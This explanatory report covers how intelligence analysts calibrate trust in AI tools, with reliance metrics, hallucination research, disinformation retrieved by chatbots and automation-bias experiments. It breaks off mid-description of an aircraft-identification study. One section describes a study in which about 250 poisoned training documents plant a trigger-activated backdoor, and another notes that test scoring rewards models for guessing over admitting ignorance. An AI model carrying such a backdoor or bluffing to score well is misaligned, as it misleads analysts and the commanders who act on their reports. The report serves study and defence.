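# Calibrating analysts' trust in unreliable AI outputs, and testing it with wargames and red teams

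## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is for the task and conditions at hand. The idea comes from research on automation in aircraft, ships and industrial plants. It now matters to intelligence analysts and military staffs because many of them use artificial intelligence (AI) tools whose outputs read well but are sometimes wrong, because the model erred or an adversary tampered with its data. Analysts who believe every output will pass some errors on to people who act on them, while those who believe none will lose whatever the tool gets right, which may be a great deal.

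### What analysts do and where AI comes in

An intelligence analyst answers questions about things that other people are often trying to hide, such as whether a brigade is preparing to move or what a factory has started to make. She works from pieces of evidence such as satellite photographs, intercepted messages, reports from human sources, news and social media posts. Much of it is in foreign languages and some of it is false. She decides which pieces are relevant to the question and how much to believe each one. She then writes a judgement, usually stating how likely it is and how much confidence the evidence supports.

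An analyst's readers are commanders and their planners, ministers and officials. They seldom see the raw material, so a commander who reads that an airfield is probably empty has to assume that somebody checked.

Analysts use AI tools at almost every step of their work. Search software picks a few dozen documents out of millions, machine translation turns foreign text into the analyst's own language, and image recognition marks vehicles, ships or aircraft in photographs. Language models, programs that generate text in reply to a written request, summarise long reports and draft paragraphs of the finished product. All of these can serve as decision-support systems, meaning software that analyses data and offers findings or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. Some of their errors are easier to see than others. A careful analyst can spot a wrong label by comparing it with the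 photograph beside it, but nothing on the screen shows that the search software missed a document.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have long used wargames and red teams to test their plans, and can also use them to test how people handle AI outputs. A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and then face the consequences. The organisers can give the players new information during the game, including deliberately wrong AI outputs. A red team is a group assigned to challenge or attack a plan, a system or a way of working to expose its weaknesses. Its members might plant a false document in a database that an AI tool searches, or argue against a conclusion that everyone else has accepted.

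### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who reviewed research on how people use automation. They used "misuse" for over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and poor decisions, and "disuse" for neglect of automation, which they traced most often to false alarms. "Abuse" was their term for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. The third term is useful because over-reliance can easily look like one analyst's failing. An agency that halves the time for checking because it has bought a summarising tool is partly responsible if its analysts then rely on the tool too much.

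Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the risky position that a person ends up in. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, sorted these definitions with a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. They defined trust as the attitude that a person or a machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which for an analyst means whether she follows, checks, changes or rejects an AI output.

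Circumstances can make people's reliance on automation differ from their trust in it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or for whom switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Relying on automation without trusting it is probably more common in intelligence work. An analyst with forty documents in a language she cannot read, and a deadline that evening, will rely on machine translation whether or not she trusts it.

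Over-reliance means following AI outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting ones that are right. Some researchers instead define over-reliance by comparison with what the person would have achieved unaided. Over-trust and under-trust are the attitudes that lead to these behaviors.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They add two properties that can be poor even when the overall match is good. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a translation tool renders 95% of sentences correctly in a major language and 60% in a regional dialect, an analyst whose trust drops only from "high" to "fairly high" has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function and a particular moment. An image-recognition tool may be good at identifying ships and poor at identifying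 vehicles under netting, and it may be worse this week than last because snow has fallen or an adversary has repainted its trucks. An analyst whose trust matches the tool's average performance can still trust it too much on some tasks or days and too little on others.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. For example, an analyst makes an omission error if she overlooks a missile launcher because the software drew no box around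 it. She makes a commission error if the software labels a fuel truck as a launcher and she reports a launcher, even though she could check the photograph.

Omission errors are harder to measure than commission errors, because there is no accepted output to count. Skitka measured them by comparing students who had a monitoring aid with students who had none. Both groups were scored on the same six events, which the aid failed to announce. The measures below mostly detect commission errors, so a tester who also wants to measure omissions needs a similar comparison.

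Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is known to be the better guide. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies on forecasting. In the first, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done on their course. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before choosing whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, participants saw how the model's forecasts compared with the true results, how their own did, both, or neither. Those who had seen the model's results, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it, including people who had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

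In all five studies the model was the better forecaster, and the definition of algorithm aversion depends on that. An analyst who abandons a tool after one bad error may be showing algorithm aversion, or she may be using good judgment if the error was a sign that somebody had altered the tool's data. Her refusal looks the same either way, so an observer has to know how good the tool is under current conditions before calling the refusal a bias.

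### Recording the answer before and after

The simplest measure of reliance is how often the user's final answer agrees with the AI's. But as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, this also counts cases where the user would have given the same answer without the AI.

Researchers therefore usually record two answers. In Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust* (2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, with 30 problems per participant. For each problem, participants gave an answer alone, saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that recording the first answer also lets an experimenter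 work out how well the person alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of the two would have done.

Researchers can infer reliance from a person's final answer only when their first answer differed from the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes in these cases. If the person was right and the AI wrong, the person either keeps the right answer or gives it up (over-reliance). If the person was wrong and the AI right, the person either accepts the correction or keeps the wrong answer (under-reliance).

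Three rates follow, in the form that Srinivasan and Thomason use:

- The switch rate is the share of all disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer.
- The over-reliance rate is the share of disagreements with a wrong AI answer in which the person adopts it.
- The under-reliance rate is the share of disagreements with a right AI answer in which the person refuses it.

Suppose an analyst answers a long series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photograph shows an air-defence radar, and disagrees with the AI 40 times. The AI is right in 25 of these cases and wrong in 15. She switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the cases where it is right and 6 of the cases where it is wrong, so her switch rate is 21 out of 40, or 52.5%. She rejects 10 of the 25 right answers, so her under-reliance rate is 40%. She accepts 6 of the 15 wrong ones, so her over-reliance rate is also 40%.

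A colleague who always switches has a switch rate of 100%, no under-reliance, and an over-reliance rate of 100%. A middling switch rate is not necessarily healthy either, as shown by the last two rows of the table, which describe analysts with the same switch rate as the first analyst.

| Analyst | Switches when the AI is right (of 25) | Switches when the AI is wrong (of 15) | Switch rate | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Right final answers (of 40) |
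|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 15 | 6 | 52.5% | 40% | 40% | 24 |
| Always switches | 25 | 15 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 25 |
| Discerning | 21 | 0 | 52.5% | 16% | 0% | 36 |
| Perverse | 6 | 15 | 52.5% | 76% | 100% | 6 |

Switch rate alone doesn't show whether an analyst's trust is calibrated. The discerning analyst and the perverse one switch equally often, but the discerning analyst ends up right 36 times in 40 and the perverse one 6 times.

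The last column can also mislead. The analyst who always switches is right 25 times, once more than the analyst in the worked example, but she exercises no judgement, so her score is simply the AI's score. If the AI degrades and is right in only 15 of 40 disagreements, the analyst who always switches falls to 15 right answers, while the analyst in the worked example stays at 24, provided her two rates hold. A test that measures only accuracy, and only while the AI is working well, will therefore favour a user who would catch none of its errors when it fails.

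Researchers do not all use the same denominator for these rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and its main criticism is that the field has not settled on common ones. A reader comparing two over-reliance figures should therefore first check the denominators. Rates based on few cases are also imprecise. Six acceptances out of 15 is 40%, but the analyst's true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 20% and 64%. Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, so there is little evidence about what rates are normal among trained analysts.

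The before-and-after design also changes what it measures. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a known way to make them think harder, and *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which such techniques reduced over-reliance. Many analysts at work see the AI's output first, so their over-reliance is probably higher than a before-and-after test would show.

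### Sensitivity and leaning

An analyst's over- and under-reliance rates depend on how well she can tell right outputs from wrong ones and on her general tendency to accept or refuse outputs, whatever they are. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of how people distinguish a signal from noise, separates these two factors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to AI advice, using sensitivity (d′) for the ability and criterion (c) for the tendency. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person needs before accepting an output.

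The calculation needs two proportions. Let H be the share of right AI answers that the person adopts in a disagreement, and F the share of wrong ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, counted in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the person adopts right and wrong answers equally often, so she is not telling them apart at all. A positive c means that she leans towards refusing, and a negative c that she leans towards accepting.

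The analyst in the worked example has an H of 0.60 and an F of 0.40, which gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of zero. She has only a weak ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and no overall tendency to accept or reject them. Her colleague who always switches has an H and an F of 1.00, so we can't tell from the colleague's acceptances which outputs are right.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets of human decisions, from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with a correct AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When they were correct and the AI was not, they kept their own answer 80% of the time and switched in the other 20%. Putting the two switching rates, 0.34 and 0.20, into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. These estimates are rough, since pooled averages blur differences between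 people and tasks. Still, they suggest that these decision-makers sorted right from wrong about as weakly as the analyst in the example, and held strongly to their first answers. Judged by over-reliance rate alone (20%, against her 40%), they would have seemed better calibrated than she was.

Overall accuracy can also hide a bias. In the experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, participants reached similar accuracy with different designs of the AI tool, but the designs that offered a recommendation made them more willing to accept on less evidence.

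The right leaning depends on how often the tool is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an AI tool is right in nine out of ten disagreements with an analyst, and she has no means of checking, she should lean heavily towards accepting its outputs. She should lean towards rejecting them once she has reason to think that someone has altered the tool's data. Harm matters because missing a real warning and raising a false one are seldom equally harmful. Calibration, as Lee and See use the term, largely means getting this leaning right for the tool as a whole, while resolution and specificity are closer to sensitivity. A general warning to be careful can shift an analyst's leaning without changing her sensitivity, so she accepts fewer wrong outputs but also rejects more right ones.

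### When stated trust and behaviour part

Many studies take the easier route of asking people how much they trust a tool, but the answers can be badly misleading. In Skitka's experiment, the students with the monitoring aid flew a simple computer simulation while watching gauges and a map. They had been told beforehand that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid's directives were correct 94% of the time, but when asked afterwards, the students estimated about 82% on average. Those estimates suggested that they trusted the aid too little. Yet on the six occasions when its directives contradicted the instruments, the students followed them 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

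The question itself may be part of the explanation. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or who felt that it relieved them of responsibility, did make more errors of both kinds, so those items measured something that the percentage estimate did not. Workload may also matter, because the students had to follow a moving target with a joystick, and every glance at a gauge took attention away from it.

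Raees and Papangelis describe other ways in which trust and reliance can differ. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without judging its advice case by case. Someone else may distrust a system but have to use it. Behaviour is therefore an imperfect guide to trust. An analyst who follows a tool under deadline is relying on it but may not trust it.

Questionnaires still have some value. Srinivasan and Thomason asked for a trust rating after every case and found that the ratings correlated with what people did next: doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Repeated ratings from one person may well be more useful than a single rating at the end. But these doctors learned the right answer after each case and could adjust, whereas intelligence analysts may wait months to find out whether a judgement was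 correct, and sometimes never do.

### Answers that are not yes or no

All of the rates above apply to cases where the AI gives one answer and the user either accepts or rejects it. When the answer is a number, the user can also move part of the way towards it. The weight of advice measures this as the distance the user moves towards the AI's figure, divided by the gap between that figure and the user's first estimate. An analyst who counts 200 vehicles, sees an AI estimate of 300 and then reports 250 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

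Trust is harder to measure when the AI's output is text. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the older measures fail with language models because a user may keep one claim in a paragraph and drop the next, and because a long exchange has no single moment of decision. Ashktorab and colleagues saw some of this when 34 people wrote answers to personnel questions with the help of a language model that sometimes invented facts. Participants often added the model's text to the end of an answer that was already correct, even when the two conflicted, so they neither switched to the model's answer nor rejected it. In an intelligence report, combining conflicting answers this way would leave the commander with a paragraph that contradicts itself.

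A tester can break a draft into separate claims and score each one as kept, changed or removed. This allows the familiar rates to be calculated again, but it takes a lot of labour. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest measuring how much the user edits the model's text and recording whether the user opens the sources. The record of opened sources is especially useful for analysts. If an analyst passes on a correct summary without opening any of its sources, her over-reliance rate stays at zero, and only that record shows that she had no way of catching an error.

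## How an AI output comes to be plausible and wrong

Checking an AI output against its sources exposes only some errors, depending on where they began. If a language model invented a detail, the analyst can search the documents and find that it isn't there. But if an adversary planted a false document among them, the output will match its source, and the check will only make her more confident.

### Fabrication

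In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to produce text that resembles an enormous collection of existing text. It can then write in the style of a news report or a biography, whether or not the collection contained the facts for a particular one. When asked about something the collection barely covered, the model often writes a fluent sentence with an invented fact in it, which researchers call a hallucination.

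In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. Each reply looked exactly like a correct one. Repeating the question would have exposed the problem here because the dates differed, but a model can also give the same fabricated answer every time.

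Their explanation starts from a simpler task. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and suppose that the model's own probabilities decide which is which. Misspellings are easy to sort because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays are hard because nothing about a person predicts the date. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate in writing (err) has a floor that depends on its error rate in sorting (err_sort):

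err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones. It is tiny for a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and its training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. When both terms are small, a model that is bad at sorting valid answers from wrong ones will write falsehoods at a rate at least about twice its sorting error rate, even if its training text contained no errors.

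For facts that follow no pattern, the lowest error rate to expect from a model that has only been pretrained is roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Much of what an intelligence analyst wants to know, such as who took over an obscure battalion last spring, has probably appeared in public text once or never.

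None of this makes fabrication inevitable. A program that looked answers up in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate, and developers could use the later stages of training to push a model in that direction. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are usually tested works against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten well-known tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

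"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and "I don't know", which scores 0, is the better reply. The paper's argument about scoring is less secure than its proof about pretraining, because it rests on a survey of tests and not on an experiment showing that changing the scoring reduces fabrication.

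### What the wording of an answer reveals

A model learns what a confident factual sentence looks like from nearly every page of its training text, but a given fact may appear on only one page. The model can therefore write a confident sentence even when it hasn't learned the fact. Kalai and colleagues add that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" when the honest answer would be "sometime in autumn".

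This undermines analysts' habit of trusting specific detail, which serves them fairly well with people. A human source who names the street and the date has either been there or taken the trouble to invent them, and the analyst may catch the invention. A language model can add a street name without that effort. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking language models about the claims it was checking. One involved a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. ChatGPT answered that the video matched footage posted by the Israeli outlet N12 on 26 October 2024, showing a residential building on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv. The answer was wrong, but the outlet, date and address, which an analyst would normally welcome as leads, made it look researched.

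Hedges are a little more informative, if the reader gets to them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a question to Meta AI about a false claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. The answer attributed the claim to a report that the magazine *Le Point* had never published. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that no official confirmation had turned up, and it repeated this caution at the end. A caveat like this is a good reason to check an answer, but the lack of one doesn't justify skipping the check.

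### How often 2026 models get facts wrong

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for declining to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right.

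| Model and setting | Net score | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but about one in four of its definite answers was wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, which left far more questions unanswered, the figure was about one in fourteen. The net score deducts one point per error, which suits a user who will accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If each error deducted nine points, as in the 90% threshold above, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about −130 and Gemini 4 Carbon about +17. That comparison is a little unfair, because the models were not told of such a penalty and might have declined more often if they had been. Still, an analyst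 choosing between them should consider how often each model is wrong before considering its accuracy.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, which limits its usefulness even though its answers are very safe to believe.

These error rates don't apply to an analyst's work. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which raises the rates. The test also measures what a model can recall from memory, whereas many workplace tools search for documents before answering, and it doesn't cover military intelligence.

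### Unfamiliar conditions and stale or missing data

A model is also more likely to err when its input differs from its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Suppose an image-recognition tool learned to identify trucks from summer photographs, and an analyst gives it one taken after heavy snow. The tool still draws a box and prints a label. She can see the snow, but unless someone has told her about the training photographs, she has no reason to think it matters. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift among the causes of error in language models too. It is harder to spot there because a question in plain English does not look unusual.

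Stale data can lead a model to answer an ordinary question with something that used to be true. The model's training text ends on some date, and without newer documents it will describe the world as of that date in the present tense. Full Fact saw Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, deny that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York when he was already in office. Full Fact did not establish the cause, but outdated training text would produce this error.

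Missing data is worse for the user, since she cannot look at a document that isn't there. Full Fact's trial shows how much a missing document can matter. Its staff put each question to the models just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged aircraft window gave the right answer once the fact-check was online. Of the 39 major errors recorded in five months, 33 came before publication and 6 after. The models often seem to have been repeating other people's checks, and an analyst working on this morning's events is usually asking before anyone has checked them.

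Many of the 39 errors concerned images of war. ChatGPT identified a video-game clip as real footage of Israeli missile defences, and Grok mistook a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia for one in Tel Aviv during an Iranian attack. Models also rejected genuine footage, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled a video of a real market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. Several models often made the same mistake, so a second chatbot's agreement is weak confirmation.

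Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel instead of the consumer product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI's two points are fair. Google's retest is less persuasive, because by then Full Fact's articles were available for Gemini to find.

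### False material in the documents a model retrieves

Developers tackled stale answers by connecting models to search. The software finds documents related to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. If the documents are false, the model can summarize them faithfully and still be wrong. The user sees a current answer with citations that may well support it.

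NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims circulating in the news. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) covers 330 answers from 11 chatbots for June 2025. Of these, 94 (28%) repeated a false claim, 198 refuted it and 38 did neither. War broke out between Israel and Iran that month, and Talbot and Olson argue that false claims spread before reliable reporting could catch up.

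The rate fell to 20% in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and rose to 35% in August, which NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared with 18% a year earlier. The rate moved from 28% to 20% to 35% in three months, so it probably depends a good deal on which claims are circulating, and a comparison of two Augusts is weak evidence of a trend. The January 2026 edition, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), put the rate at just over 28% for 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, on ten claims. The public summary of NewsGuard's May 2026 edition gives no rate.

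The evidence is better that the way chatbots fail has changed. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that they declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they gained web search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that search and fewer refusals also made them more accurate on some questions. But when a chatbot refuses to answer, an analyst at least knows that she has to look elsewhere.

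A test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026 gives a more favourable picture. The researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and asked six chatbots two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left a falsehood entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search did. NPR counted a search as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time. An analyst who switches from a chatbot to a plain search engine may therefore be no safer from planted stories.

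According to the same report, Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give more false information when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Intelligence agencies face these conditions in much of their work. NPR also found that Claude's unsuccessful answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did.

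Citations help only if they support the text. Research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. A reader who opens the sources can catch this kind of error, but has to check each claim.

### Poisoned training data

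An adversary can also try to plant harmful material in a model's training text, an attack researchers call data poisoning. Pretraining draws heavily on the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with about 250 at every model size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the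 largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The main effect they tested was modest. A poisoned model produced gibberish when its input contained a particular trigger phrase, and otherwise behaved normally. In smaller experiments, poisoned models switched from English to German or complied with harmful requests they should have refused. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. The models were also much smaller than many now in commercial use, and nobody in these experiments made a model slant its assessment of a particular country or weapon, which may or may not be harder to do.

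A poisoned model that gave a slightly wrong answer about one subject would not alert an analyst the way gibberish would. Ordinary tests could also miss the problem, because the wrong answer appears only when the trigger is present. The user has even less evidence to check than with a planted document, since the false material has no citation and may have entered the model years earlier.

Training text can be slanted even if nobody meant to influence AI. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English. The researchers attributed this to the government's control of Chinese-language media. On this subject, an analyst who reads Chinese could get less accurate answers by asking in Chinese, though she might reasonably expect better ones.

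### Deceived sensors

AI tools that work on photographs, radar returns or position signals can be wrong because the measurement is misleading. An adversary may put an inflatable tank in a field, paint a truck to look like something else, or broadcast a false position for a ship. The tool receives a clear signal and gives it the label that fits, so the data may justify a high confidence figure, and the user sees a sharp picture with a sensible label. Only another source, such as a different type of sensor or a human report, is likely to reveal the deception.

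Sensor data can also mislead when people misread it. During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, social media posts claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had switched off its transponder, the device that broadcasts an aircraft's position, and flown secretly to Iran. As evidence, they included a screenshot from the tracking site Flightradar24 that showed a plane icon above Iran and a route of Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline partly owned by a Chinese state carrier. Talbot and Olson looked up the flight numbers and found that none of the planes had entered Iranian airspace, which Flightradar24 and Cargolux confirmed.

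By then newspapers including *The Telegraph* had published the claim. Six days after it first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether Flightradar24's data showed such flights, and six said yes. The AI-run account of the search company Perplexity posted that "multiple credible reports" supported the story. Grok's account added its own inference that the flights were a secret operation, "likely involving military equipment or sanctioned goods". Nobody had tampered with the tracking data. The chatbots relied on the newspapers' account of what it showed.

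### Random and targeted errors

A tool's average accuracy is reassuring if its errors fall at random. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 photographs of airfields, and ten of them show the base from which an attack will come. A tool that is right 95% of the time will mislabel 50 of the 1,000. If those errors are scattered at random, the ten photographs that matter will contain half an error on average, and there is a 60% chance that all ten will be labeled correctly. A single wrong label would stand out against nine correct ones.

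Now suppose an adversary has hidden the aircraft at that base, so the tool reports "empty" for all ten photographs and is right about the other 990. Its accuracy is 99%, so it looks better than the first tool on any overall measure. The analyst gets ten reports that the base is empty, and their consistency makes them more convincing.

NewsGuard's August 2025 audit of ten chatbots gives a small, real example of even the most accurate chatbot repeating a planted story. Claude had the lowest error rate, at 10%, but was one of six that repeated an invented insult attributed to the leader of Moldova's parliament. A Russian influence operation had spread the insult through the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites.

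Errors that no adversary causes also cluster, on rarely recorded facts, breaking news and snow-covered trucks. Those weak spots stay the same, so testers can find them and warn users, but an adversary can respond to a repair. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda sites directly in March 2025, then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

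## Why analysts accept wrong outputs and reject right ones

Whether a wrong AI output ends up in an intelligence report depends partly on the analyst who reads it. She may accept it because she has no time to check, because the tool has been right for weeks, or because she doubts her own judgement. The same analyst may also reject a correct output, even on the same day, because she is too sure of herself or has just watched the tool fail.

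### Saving effort

Checking an output takes time even when the output is right. Suppose a tool labels vehicles in photographs and an analyst needs ten minutes to verify a label. If one label in five is wrong, finding an error takes her 50 minutes on average. If one in a hundred is wrong, it takes more than 16 hours. It is therefore reasonable for her to check less as the tool improves, and a deadline gives her another reason to. But unless she can tell which labels are likely to be wrong, she will skip checks on those too.

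*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) defines "cognitive offloading" as handing work to an automated system and then monitoring it less than its accuracy or the importance of the task warrants. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured something similar in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants decided whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and an AI tool gave them the probability that each was. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the tool rated it certain to be true than when it gave a probability of 50%.

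Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort made people's own information only slightly less reliable on average, mostly on statements that the tool rated as probably false. That is reassuring for a tool whose probabilities are accurate, as this one's were. But if a tool gives wrong answers with high confidence, users who save effort in the same way will check those answers least.

### Long runs of correct outputs

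A tool that is nearly always right can lead its users to make more mistakes when it fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Occasional failures probably remind people to keep checking. A constantly accurate tool gives few such reminders, and users who have stopped checking miss even those because they take the wrong outputs to be correct.

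Even a genuine run of successes is weaker evidence of a tool's reliability than it seems. A tool that gets nearly 6% of cases wrong could still produce fifty correct outputs in a row, and the run is evidence only about the kinds of cases the analyst has seen.

### Misjudging one's own skill

People deciding whether to take advice have to compare it with their own judgement, so misjudging their own skill can mislead them as badly as misjudging the tool. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, education and occupation. In each of 20 cases, participants gave an answer and said how sure they were, saw an AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The researchers expected people who were wrong but confident to reject correct advice, and people who were right but unsure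 to accept wrong advice.

Participants whose confidence poorly matched their accuracy showed more under-reliance and more over-reliance on the AI. The correlations were moderate, at 0.40 for under-reliance and 0.34 for over-reliance (0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one). Lack of skill may explain part of them, because Ma and colleagues counted over-reliance whenever the final answer was wrong after wrong advice, even if the person had made the same mistake unaided. Someone who was bad at guessing incomes would therefore have scored high on both errors even if they ignored the AI.

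A later experiment in the same paper is more informative because it tried to change people's confidence. Helping participants match their confidence to their accuracy reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance. Overconfidence therefore seems to make people reject good advice, but the evidence that self-doubt makes them accept bad advice is weaker.

### After a visible error

An analyst who sees a tool label a school bus as a missile launcher may stop trusting it altogether, even though it may still be better than she is at interpreting difficult photographs. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier research in which distrust rose after a system failed, even if the system was normally highly reliable. Participants in forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and his co-authors reacted similarly when they saw a statistical model's errors.

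One error should usually change an analyst's opinion of a tool very little. If the tool has been right in 180 of 200 cases, another mistake lowers its record from 90% to 89.6%. If an analyst who is right 75% of the time on her own drops the tool because of that mistake, she can expect about 15 more wrong answers in the next 100 cases. A sharp loss of trust makes sense only if the error suggests that something has changed, such as the tool's data.

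Errors reduce people's trust in a tool only when people notice them. Users may therefore abandon a tool that makes silly mistakes on easy cases but keep using one that makes plausible mistakes on hard cases, even though the second may well be more dangerous for an intelligence agency.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Most early research on automation bias involved pilots, doctors or students. Horowitz and Kahn tested it on a military task with a much larger group, surveying about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's.

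They first had five practice rounds with clear pictures, no time limit, and feedback on each answer. Ten harder rounds followed, in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. After they answered, an adviser usually gave its own identification, and they could keep their answer or change it. The experimenters varied three things at random:

- whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
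- whether they described it as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training;
- whether its advice was right or wrong.

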